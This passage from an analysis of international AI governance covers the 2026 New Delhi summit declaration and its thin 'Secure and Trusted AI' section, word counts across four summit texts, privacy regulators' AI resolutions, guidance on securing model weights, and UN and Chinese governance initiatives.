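MP-IDSA also warned that frameworks for "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI could become a pretext for denying developing countries access to frontier systems. It wanted any definition of unsafe AI to be precise and transparent, so that no government could apply it at its own discretion. It also proposed lighter obligations for AI in fields such as farming advice and neglected diseases, with continued scrutiny of high-risk uses such as surveillance. The fear had some basis, because the recent American measures that MP-IDSA lists include a set of export controls, now rescinded, titled "Responsible AI Diffusion".

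Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's IndiaAI Mission and a lead organiser, told Transformer that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". But he thought the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park, because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". This is the weakest part of the case, because two years without a disaster are little evidence about newer models. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

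The argument about access is much stronger, and some safety specialists accept part of it. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, called the field's failure to bring in the Global South "a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed, and planned to use the summit to launch a research network on AI safety in the Global South. But a country that imports its AI models also imports their failures, which gives it a reason to want safety on the agenda alongside access.

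Indian officials also interpreted "impact" mostly as benefit. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026), Perrigo reports that delegates heard little about the danger AI coding tools might pose to India's vast technology workforce. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary was still waiting for discussions on "job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that audits AI systems, was more sympathetic and liked the summit's tagline, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", because it made human flourishing a respectable subject for a meeting on AI.

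### The passage on secure and trusted AI

The working group had "safe" in its name, but the corresponding section of the declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), that section is three sentences long and makes up about 100 of the declaration's roughly 890 words.

In the opening sentence, governments describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Their reasoning is much the same as in the OECD's 2019 preamble: security matters because people will not adopt a technology they distrust. At Bletchley Park, governments had instead cited the possibility of serious and even catastrophic harm.

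Only the middle sentence is about what might go wrong. In it, governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without explaining whose security they mean. The phrase could refer to hackers stealing a model, criminals using one for a cyberattack, or a threat to the state. The word "potential" weakens the statement further by leaving open whether there is any problem to understand.

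They then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In Seoul, ministers had given governments specific tasks, but the New Delhi measures are voluntary and led by companies. Only the policy frameworks leave room for law, and each government can decide which ones are appropriate. The EU can read the phrase as support for its AI Act, and the United States can read it as support for the sector- and use-specific rules that Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, recommended in his speech, as MeriTalk reports.

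The Trusted AI Commons, the subject of the last sentence, would offer tools and benchmarks that anyone could use and adapt to local needs. A health ministry with no testing laboratory, for example, could take a ready-made bias test, translate it, and try it on software that a hospital wants to buy. The commons would do less about the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park, because a collection of tools doesn't give a government access to a model before its release.

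One participant wrote in IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the talk of shared tooling in New Delhi almost seemed like a return to the discussions at Bletchley Park. The governments at Bletchley Park had also promised "tools for safety testing", but they had named the dangers the tools were for, while the New Delhi declaration doesn't name any.

The rest of the declaration is just as undemanding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Even on access to AI, the host's own priority, governments only took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, so about three-quarters of those who accepted the declaration did not. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, criticises governments for sidestepping the concentration of computing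 power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies. She writes that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

### What companies promised

At the opening ceremony on 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as reported in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Thirteen developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen their testing in languages and cultures in which AI performs poorly.

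The promise on usage data came from an Indian request. Transformer reports that Abhishek Singh wanted companies to share such data with governments, much as Anthropic already published its own, so that ministries could plan training. The IT ministry hoped this would help governments maximise benefits while "mitigating risks associated with technological change", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Risk therefore featured in New Delhi mainly as risk to jobs.

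Usage data alone can't show how AI affects jobs. If translators in Mumbai use a chatbot heavily, each may be earning more by finishing more work, or agencies may be about to dismiss half of them. A government would have to combine the companies' findings with employment records to tell the difference. The companies also analyse the data themselves, so they can choose what to emphasise.

The promise on languages is relevant to safety because a safeguard that stops a model from giving dangerous advice in English may fail in a language its developer hardly tested. Better evaluation could reveal such failures if companies test the safeguards as well as the quality of the answers.

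In Seoul, companies had agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", according to the text kept by AGORA. Neither New Delhi promise resembles that commitment, and the New Delhi commitments contain no thresholds or conditions for withholding a model. India also did not use the summit to press the eight Seoul signatories that had still published no framework by December 2025. Perrigo found that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk.

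Reactions differed even among people who worry about advanced AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", yet none of these subjects appeared in the official outcome. Brakel's complaint fits the text better than Russell's hope does, because the commitments contain no step towards a treaty.

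As in Paris, the biggest numbers were for investment. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology in India over the next two years. The conglomerate Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres running on renewable power. The two pledges total $210 billion, but Reliance's runs for seven years and Adani's until 2035, so they can't by themselves support his two-year forecast. The Indian government also set a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, by the end of 2026.

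### Who endorsed the declaration

Press reports differ on how many governments endorsed the text. Dawn counted 86 countries, Nolan counted 88 countries and organisations, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* both give 89. One reason is that more countries joined later, as the title of an Indian government notice, Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), suggests. Another is that some writers mix up countries and organisations. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development, whereas the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and IFAD.

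This is the broadest support any text in the series has received. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 26 endorsed this text, compared with 22 in Paris. They include five of the six that had not endorsed the Paris text, among them the United States and the United Kingdom. China also endorsed it, although few Chinese delegates attended the summit, which coincided with their New Year holiday. So did Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, which had signed none of the three earlier leaders' texts.

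Some absences from the New Delhi list are surprising for a summit meant to represent developing countries. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, had signed in Paris but are missing from the list, although Nigeria had co-chaired the working group on inclusion. The African Union Commission is also missing. These absences may have an administrative cause, but they are a reason not to treat the declaration as representing the whole Global South.

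### Counting words in four summit texts

Several commentators have compared the four summits by counting words. The table covers only the main text that leaders or national representatives adopted at each meeting: the Bletchley Declaration from the UK government, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris Statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs. The counts exclude titles, section headings, annexes and lists of countries. They include "risk-based" but not "safeguards" or "cybersecurity".

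| Word or phrase | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Risk, risks | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethics, ethical | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data protection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure, security | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 800 | 890 |

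Adjusting for the length of the texts changes the result for Seoul. "Safe" or "safety" appears about 13 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text, 18 in the Seoul text and 7 in the Paris text. By this measure, these words were most frequent in the Seoul text, although that summit had just dropped "safety" from its name.

The New Delhi declaration does not use the terms ethics, human rights, privacy, data protection, safety or risk. It therefore does not support the common account that governments stopped worrying about catastrophe and turned to ethics and rights, although the Paris text supports it slightly. Singh and colleagues describe the New Delhi declaration as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but "voluntary" is the only one of those adjectives that appears in it.

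Their own count of references to safety is 15 for Bletchley Park, 14 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and 0 for New Delhi. It differs only for Seoul, perhaps because they included the title and the word "safeguards". Sunil Abraham's website gives much higher figures for the first two summits, 82 and 38. These appear to cover more documents, since the Bletchley Park declaration uses "safe" or "safety" only 15 times. Britain also issued a chair's summary at Bletchley Park, and the Australian government lists three outcome documents from Seoul. For Paris and New Delhi, the website's figures of 6 and 0 match the single leaders' text.

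The larger series therefore seems to compare bundles of documents with single ones. It shows an 84% fall between Seoul and Paris, while the leaders' texts alone show a fall of half. The bundles are still informative, because governments that issue several papers on safety in one week are taking it seriously. But a fair comparison would also need the side documents from New Delhi, such as the guidance note on the Trusted AI Commons. The website also lists no word beginning with "open" in the New Delhi text, although governments praised "open-source AI applications" in it.

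Even an accurate count misses a good deal:

- Some words belong to names. Four of the twelve hits for safety in Seoul come from the titles of other meetings and documents, and so do two of the four for ethics in Paris.
- The same word can have unrelated meanings. The only "security" in the Bletchley text is food security.
- A count ignores strength. "Safe" in a list of seven adjectives scores the same as "safety" in a promise to build testing tools.
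- Different words can cover the same work. A laboratory in Tokyo could run the same test on a model whether its government calls the aim "safe" or "robust".
- A text leaves out the conversations around it. Brookings describes sessions in New Delhi on testing and evaluation, and Yoshua Bengio presented the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report there.

The zero counts are still better evidence than the other figures. The difference between 15 and 12 could be an accident of drafting, but it is hard to write 890 words about international cooperation on AI without using "risk" unless someone is avoiding the word, particularly when one of the seven working groups had "safe" in its name.

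### Why the text leaves out risk

The explanation from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, is that governments had come to see AI more as an economic opportunity than as a danger, and that the world in which they had put safety first had "vanished". CEPA is right about the declaration, which promises growth and wider use, but it overstates the change among governments in general. The network of testing institutes was still operating under its new name, and some of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi text were paying for it.

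Transformer predicted before the summit that India was attempting too much to achieve anything concrete. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that brings governments together on the subject, said a good consultant would have told the organisers to push one of the seven chakras, or perhaps two. The seven loosely worded initiatives support that prediction. The crowded agenda explains why the security passage is short, but it doesn't explain the passage's content. In Seoul, ministers named chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk in only a sentence or so, and a hundred words would have been enough to do that and mention loss of control as well.

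The remaining explanation is that the wording was kept thin so that both the United States and China would sign. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing divergent approaches to AI. The explanation is convincing as far as the United States is concerned. The Trump administration had refused to sign the Paris Statement, and Kratsios recalled in New Delhi that Vice President JD Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". MeriTalk observes that the emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures matches the administration's own positions. On the sidelines, the United States and India also signed a declaration for an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to the Oman Observer.

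The part about China is doubtful, because China had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions risk 18 times, and the Paris Statement, which mentions human rights three times. The United States had also signed at Bletchley Park, under President Joe Biden, so the two powers can agree on a text about catastrophic harm. By 2026, however, the US government had changed. The new endorsers, such as Russia, Iran and Myanmar, may better explain the missing reference to human rights.

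Britain's signature is harder to explain by the wording. In Paris it had complained of too little clarity on global governance and too little on national security, and the New Delhi text is vaguer on both. MP-IDSA had suggested that Britain might have refused to sign in Paris partly to avoid antagonising the United States. Britain's endorsement a year later, once the United States was also willing to sign, is consistent with that.

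India may also have given up nothing. One of its lead organisers had said before the summit that the conversation had moved on. India may have written the text it wanted and found that Washington had no objections. Only earlier drafts could show whether India made concessions. Most likely, India and the United States wanted similar things, and nobody who wanted stronger language on risk, including the EU, thought it worth losing the American signature.

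How much that signature matters depends on what the summits are for. One governance expert told Transformer that the most important thing was to keep holding them, so that governments would have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, told Perrigo that frontier development was so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". If Leicht is right, the American and Chinese signatures matter more than those of the other 88 countries combined. India obtained both for a text that asks neither government to do anything about the models built on its territory.

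## Data protection and data security, 2019 to 2026

Privacy and data protection, both missing from the New Delhi declaration, have never led the agenda of an AI summit. Since 2019 governments have dealt with them mainly in trade talks, meetings of privacy regulators and joint work by cybersecurity agencies. The labels also cover several questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a clinic in Nairobi answers patients' questions with a chatbot from an American company:

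- **Privacy of personal data.** May the company train its next model on the patients' messages?
- **Control over data crossing borders.** May it store the messages in the United States, and may American police demand them there?
- **Security of the AI system.** Could an intruder steal the messages, tamper with the training data or copy the model itself?

A government can be firm on cross-border data flows but flexible on privacy. In 2019 India refused to join talks on letting data cross borders more freely, but at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 it signed texts that mentioned privacy.

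### Data free flow with trust

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust" at the World Economic Forum in January 2019. Companies and researchers can do more with data if it moves freely between countries. But people and governments are more likely to allow this if they trust the rules on privacy, intellectual property and security in the country that receives it. Abe wanted countries to build that trust through international rules.

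Governments took up the idea in two separate texts at the G20 summit in Osaka, Japan, on 28 and 29 June 2019. All members adopted the general declaration of the G20 (2019), in which leaders also welcomed the G20 AI Principles. They wrote that data flows raise productivity and innovation but also bring "challenges related to privacy, data protection, intellectual property rights, and security", and that legal frameworks, "both domestic and international", should be respected. A government that requires banks to keep payment records inside the country could accept this wording, because that requirement is part of its domestic legal framework.

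Third World Network, which follows trade talks from the viewpoint of developing countries, reports that Japan and Australia differed sharply with India, South Africa and China before leaders settled the text. An unnamed participant, apparently from the latter group, said the final version had "taken on board our core concerns".

Fewer governments accepted the other text, the Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy. It launched the Osaka Track, talks meant to lead to common rules on electronic commerce and data. The EU, the United States, China and 21 others signed it, according to *G20 Osaka Track international agreement on cross border data flows* by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Palit's *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20* (2019) names India, Indonesia and South Africa as the G20 members that stayed out. Scroll.in's *G20 summit* adds Egypt, which is not a G20 member.

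Business Standard's *India Not In A Position To Accept The Concept Of Data Free* (2020) reports that India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told the G20 in September 2020 why India had refused. He said that governments did not understand the concept well and that many countries' laws did not cover it fully. India was still preparing its data protection and e-commerce laws and wanted freedom to finish them. He also called data "a potent tool for development" and feared that unrestricted flows would widen the digital divide. The Takshashila Institution's *What does refusal to sign the Osaka Track mean for India?* describes the underlying sentiment as the view that data is national wealth, so as much of it as possible should stay in the country.

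Palit, a trade specialist at the National University of Singapore, thought India was acting largely because it believed personal data is safe only inside the country. Goyal's reasons were more economic. If a foreign company trains a model on Indian hospital records and sells it back to Indian hospitals, India may feel it has lost something even if no patient's privacy was harmed, and better privacy rules abroad would not change that.

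Argentina, Brazil, Nigeria, Senegal and Vietnam all joined the Osaka Track, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries. Palit argued that India had given up influence for nothing by staying out, since joining the talks did not oblige anyone to accept their results. China's conduct supports his argument, because China signed the Osaka text yet insisted in the wider trade talks on more discussion before negotiators took up data flows and storage.

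### China's Global Data Security Initiative

On 8 September 2020 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security. The Trump administration was then promoting its Clean Network programme, which aimed to exclude Chinese technology from global internet infrastructure. Many observers saw the proposal as a response to Clean Network, according to *China’s ‘Global Data Security Initiative’* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

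The initiative has eight points, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020) sets out in full. They deal with all three questions about data, and with trade as well:

| Subject | What China proposed |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Act against violations of personal information; do not conduct mass surveillance of other states |
| Borders | Companies should obey the laws of host countries, and governments should not force their own companies to bring home data gathered abroad |
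| Borders | Do not ask companies for data located in another state without that state's permission |
| Borders | Police who need data from abroad should use judicial assistance or other appropriate channels |
| System security | Do not damage other states' critical infrastructure or steal important data |
| System security | Companies should not install backdoors, hidden ways into a product, to obtain user data illegally |
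| Trade | Treat data security objectively and keep supply chains open |
| Trade | Companies should not exploit users' dependence on their products |

Several of these points describe things China accuses the United States of doing. DigiChina connects them with the American surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, and with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities order companies to hand over data stored abroad. Wang promised that his government would not ask Chinese companies to transfer overseas data in breach of other countries' laws. The initiative has no inspection system that would let other governments check whether China keeps this promise.

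The ban on forcing companies to bring data home covers only data gathered abroad, so China could support it and still require companies to keep data gathered in China inside the country. This is the main difference from Abe's proposal, in which Japan started from the free movement of data and asked what conditions would make it acceptable. China started from each state's authority over data on its own territory.

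Chinese officials adapted the proposal to their audience. President Xi Jinping stressed security to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members are mostly autocracies, and the digital economy to the G20. DigiChina lists Russia, Tanzania, Pakistan, Ecuador, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as supporters, but some of this support was weak. According to a Chinese government summary, ASEAN members "attach great importance" to the initiative. The Arab League went further and agreed on a data security text with China in March 2021.

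### What became of the two proposals

The G7 has continued to support Japan's idea of "data free flow with trust" and created the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership to put it into practice. The OECD also runs an expert community that tries to turn the concept into policy, according to its *Data free flow with trust*. Progress has been slow. In March 2026, the Global Solutions Initiative (2026) found that it was still difficult to say what "trust" requires in practice.

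On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) reaffirmed their commitment to the idea. They also wanted to preserve governments' ability to pursue "legitimate public policy objectives", so even the countries most in favour of free data flows leave room for exceptions. Japan's vice-minister called the idea a key concept underpinning all four of the meeting's priorities, according to the Japanese Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting*. It was not one of the four priorities, and the ministers announced no new step to carry it out.

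China promoted its initiative much less after 2020. The last diplomatic mention in DigiChina's record, which ends in March 2022, was in a joint statement with Ecuador that February. In November 2024 the Chinese government proposed a separate initiative on cross-border data flows, which suggests that it still wants to shape the rules.

India passed a data protection law in 2023, so one of Goyal's objections is now much weaker. His argument about who gains from data has become more relevant because AI developers now need so much of it. Neither the Japanese nor the Chinese proposal has produced a rule that all the large economies follow.

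### What privacy regulators have agreed on AI

Data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL, are the public bodies that enforce privacy laws. Authorities from around the world meet at the annual conference of the Global Privacy Assembly, and since 2021 those from the G7 countries have also held a smaller roundtable. Their joint texts are not binding, but many of the authorities can investigate and fine companies in their own jurisdictions. Developers can therefore learn from a resolution how regulators are likely to interpret existing law, which they can rarely learn from a summit declaration.

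The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* and CNIL's *Membership and outcomes* (2026) show how data protection regulators' work on AI has grown. The table combines these two lists with the regulators' newest texts.

| Year | Global Privacy Assembly | G7 roundtable |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Accountability in developing and using AI | Not yet founded |
| 2022 | Facial recognition | No separate statement on AI |
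| 2023 | Generative AI; AI and employment | Generative AI |
| 2024 | No resolution with AI in its title | Trustworthy AI; AI and children |
| 2025 | Personal data used to train models; human oversight of AI decisions | Responsible innovation and children's privacy |
| 2026 | AI in education; agentic AI | Age checks online; children's privacy and connected devices |

Regulators took up some of these subjects before heads of government did. The G7 data protection authorities discussed generative AI in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit. In 2025 the Global Privacy Assembly concentrated on AI more than before. It adopted three resolutions, mainly about AI, after five in 2024 and seven in 2023 that covered a wider range of subjects, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025).

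The newest resolutions come from the Assembly's conference in Brussels in November 2026. According to CNIL's *AI and Education*, authorities set out 11 principles in the resolution on education, beginning with the best interests of the child. Most of the others apply familiar data protection rules to AI. Schools and suppliers need a legal basis for using pupils' data, must strictly limit the purpose, should assess the privacy risks and should not keep the data too long. For instance, the maker of a maths tutoring program could not simply reuse its record of a pupil's mistakes to sell the family something else. The authorities also promised to stress the need for laws on AI in schools, which would go beyond interpreting existing laws.

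The Assembly adopted another resolution on agentic AI, or AI agents, which make old privacy questions harder. An assistant that books a medical appointment may read its user's email and calendar and pass health details to several other companies' software. If the details leak, the user may not know which company to complain to. In their *Communiqué* (2026) of 25 and 26 June, the G7 data protection and privacy authorities raised the same concerns about long supply chains, automated decisions and less human intervention, but promised only to keep sharing information. The Assembly agreed on its resolution five months later.

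Regulators spend much of their time on children and fake images. According to CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children*, the G7 authorities adopted a statement on checking users' ages without collecting more data than necessary, and a paper on connected home devices. They also discussed sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated fakes, often of people who never consented. In a separate joint statement, 61 authorities expressed serious concern about such images, according to *International conferences*, a page from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS).

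These meetings give small jurisdictions more influence than they have at AI summits. Guernsey, an island with about 65,000 people, has a seat on the Assembly's executive committee and led two panels in Brussels, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission belongs to the G7 roundtable and will chair it in 2027, although Vice President JD Vance criticised European data protection law at the Paris summit.

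### Protecting models from theft and attack

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying for that training and can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer has no reliable way to get the copy back. The other promises that companies made in Seoul therefore depend on keeping weights secure. For example, withholding a model because it could help someone make a pathogen achieves little once a criminal group has stolen it.

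After the eight numbered promises in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the companies affirmed that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The G7 had asked developers for similar protection in its Hiroshima code the year before. The Seoul pledge does not cover weights that a company publishes for anyone to download. It also sets no security standard, so a company could invest as promised and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights.

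In the texts that the Australian government republished, leaders in Seoul only "note" the companies' commitments, and governments did not adopt the pledge themselves. Ministers listed a model's robustness against "malicious adversarial attacks" among the things evaluators might consider, and leaders suggested that institutes promote suitable security practices in AI safety research.

Cybersecurity agencies have given developers more practical advice. In November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, British and American agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners from 16 other countries, which did not include China or India. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies advised developers, for example, to know where their software components come from and to control who can access a model's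 weights.

In May 2025 agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand added guidance on the data used to train and run AI systems. One of their concerns was poisoning, in which an attacker inserts false or altered records into the data. A bank's fraud detector trained on such records might learn to ignore a certain kind of theft. Both sets of guidance are voluntary, but engineers can apply them much more easily than a leaders' declaration.

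Officials often discuss attacks on AI systems together with attacks that people carry out using AI, although the two are different problems. In May 2026, G7 digital ministers made "Promoting Secure AI" the first of their four priorities and mentioned both vulnerabilities in AI systems and the misuse of AI for "malicious cyber activities". A G7 cyber working group was already studying AI that year. In December 2025, the G7 privacy authorities had also agreed on joint projects about AI agents and cybersecurity, according to MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities’ 2026 projects* (2025).

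AI-assisted cyberattacks then rose in autumn 2026. The rise came too late to explain the G7's priorities, but it gives governments a stronger reason to keep security at the top of them. Its effect on privacy regulators is less clear. The resolutions that CNIL lists from November deal with education, AI agents, privacy-enhancing technologies and money laundering, and none is mainly about AI-assisted attacks. Regulators still have good reason to care, because intruders often steal customers' records, and in many countries the company must then report the breach to the regulator. The Geneva summit in June 2027 is the first AI summit that could respond to the rise.

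### Why the summit texts stopped naming privacy

The main texts from several forums show what changed and when:

| Text | Privacy and data protection | Data crossing borders | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, Osaka, 2019 | Both named | Support for free flow with trust | Security in the digital economy |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both named | Not mentioned | Cybersecurity as an area of risk |
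| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Both named | Not mentioned | Resistance to attacks on models |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | Neither named | Not mentioned | "Secure" in a list of qualities |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Neither named | Not mentioned | "Security in AI systems" |
| G7 digital ministers, May 2026 | Both named | Support for free flow with trust | Vulnerabilities and misuse for cyberattacks |

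Ministers in Seoul named privacy among the principles for safety, but they put the protection of personal data in their chapter on innovation, beside copyright. They treated data protection as part of the legal framework that a healthy AI industry needs.

Regulators had been working on AI since 2018, and governments still named privacy at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The work in specialist forums therefore does not explain why governments began to omit privacy in Paris. The omission did limited damage because work on privacy continued in those forums.

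Disagreement over cross-border data flows explains even less. China, India and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to privacy and data protection, and India and Indonesia also signed the ministers' text in Seoul. Governments that rejected the Osaka Track had accepted similar language in the G20 declaration the same week. The disagreement may well have kept cross-border data flows off the summits' agendas, but that subject was missing from the start.

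There is better evidence that "security" has come to mean protection against cyberattacks and threats to the state. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute on those grounds. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists "AI safety" as the first subject of the May declaration, but the ministers wrote "Secure AI". So officials now use the two terms for much the same work. The security passage in the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs concerns AI systems and does not mention the people whose data they hold.

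However, this change did not displace privacy. The G7 ministers put security first but also named privacy and data protection in the same declaration. The Paris Statement neglects both privacy and cyberattacks, so concern about cyberattacks probably does not explain its neglect of privacy.

Differences in drafting seem to explain better why the Paris and New Delhi texts omit privacy. Each AI summit host starts a new text, so someone has to ask for privacy to be included. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned it in a long list of ethical concerns, but the Paris and New Delhi texts have no such list. By contrast, successive G7 presidencies have repeated a standard passage on data free flow with trust, which refers to privacy and would stay in unless officials decided to remove it. France issued the Paris Statement without privacy in February 2025, then 15 months later, in the same city, chaired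 the ministers who named privacy in the G7 declaration. The United States also agreed to that declaration, so American dislike of European privacy law can't fully explain the earlier omissions.

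## The United Nations and China-led forums, 2023 to July 2026

Britain could build its 2023 AI summit around frontier models because the summits' hosts chose their guests. The United Nations has 193 member states, and most of them have no company that builds such models. These states gain little directly from an agreement on how to test the models, and they may fear that safety rules will make AI more expensive or harder to buy. Countries that propose UN texts on AI have therefore combined safety with capacity-building. China does the same in the forums it leads, and also insists that each state should control the use of AI on its own territory.

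Forums pair safety with capacity-building partly as a bargain, but the two also overlap in practice. A health ministry that trains engineers to run a diagnostic model gains people who can notice when the model fails. The overlap depends on what the money buys, since spending on chips alone does not train anyone to test a model.

### Two General Assembly resolutions in 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other countries backed the text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The UN summary of the meeting records that governments resolved to bridge digital divides and promote safe AI, both to speed up progress towards the UN's 2030 development goals.

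The American representative told the Assembly that AI posed many existential challenges, but governments did not write about engineered pathogens or loss of control in the resolution, although some of them had at Bletchley Park four months earlier. They wrote more about human rights, which they wanted countries to protect throughout the design and use of AI. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, presented the resolution's encouragement of capacity-building as a response to the priorities of many developing countries (*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

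China led the other resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors and US support. In ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, describes the American resolution as "more general" and his own as focused on capacity-building. Governments agreed to share knowledge, find public and private money and help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) reports that they also wanted AI to be ethical and to respect human rights.

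The sponsors differed mainly in what they asked of other countries. The United States wanted governments to make AI safe and protect rights, and offered help with development as part of the package. China wanted countries with advanced AI to share more of it. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), governments also called for a fair business environment and fewer barriers to technology. China also used capacity-building as an argument against American controls. Fu took the occasion to attack a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips.

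Neither resolution is binding, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The two powers could support each other's texts at little risk, because a country could ignore any paragraph it disliked. The resolutions are better evidence of what their sponsors thought would attract support than of what any country was ready to do.

### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

The pairing led to permanent work in September 2024, when governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. The Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, covers digital policy in general, including internet access and data governance, and AI is one of its five main subjects. Governments decided to create a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue to discuss policy. They also asked for ideas for financing capacity-building, and UN Secretary-General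 António Guterres later proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI.

The Assembly took almost another year to agree how the two bodies would work, adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of the resolution, requires the panel to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and allows it to add shorter briefs to its summary report. A June 2025 draft, UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited the resolution to AI outside the military domain, the same limit the AI summits had.

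The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, starting with the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others are capacity gaps, the wider social and economic effects of AI, compatibility between national approaches, human rights, transparency with human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. Governments did not rank the subjects, and a country could endorse the whole list because it wanted one item on it.

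The separation between the panel and the Dialogue matters more for safety than the order of the list, because it lets scientists describe a danger without asking 193 governments to approve the wording.

### China's proposals and the BRICS statement

China had made its own proposal before any of these UN texts. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing, at a forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese government called for AI to be tested and assessed according to its level of risk, and for people to be able to review and trace it and always keep it under their control. It wanted companies that supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and laws, as it had in its 2020 data initiative. It also said that all countries have an equal right to develop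 AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" that would hold others back.

The United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before Xi's announcement. The Chinese proposal would limit both what AI systems may do and what other governments may withhold. A country that cannot buy the best chips has an obvious interest in the second limit, but so does a small country that fears losing access to foreign AI in a dispute it did not start.

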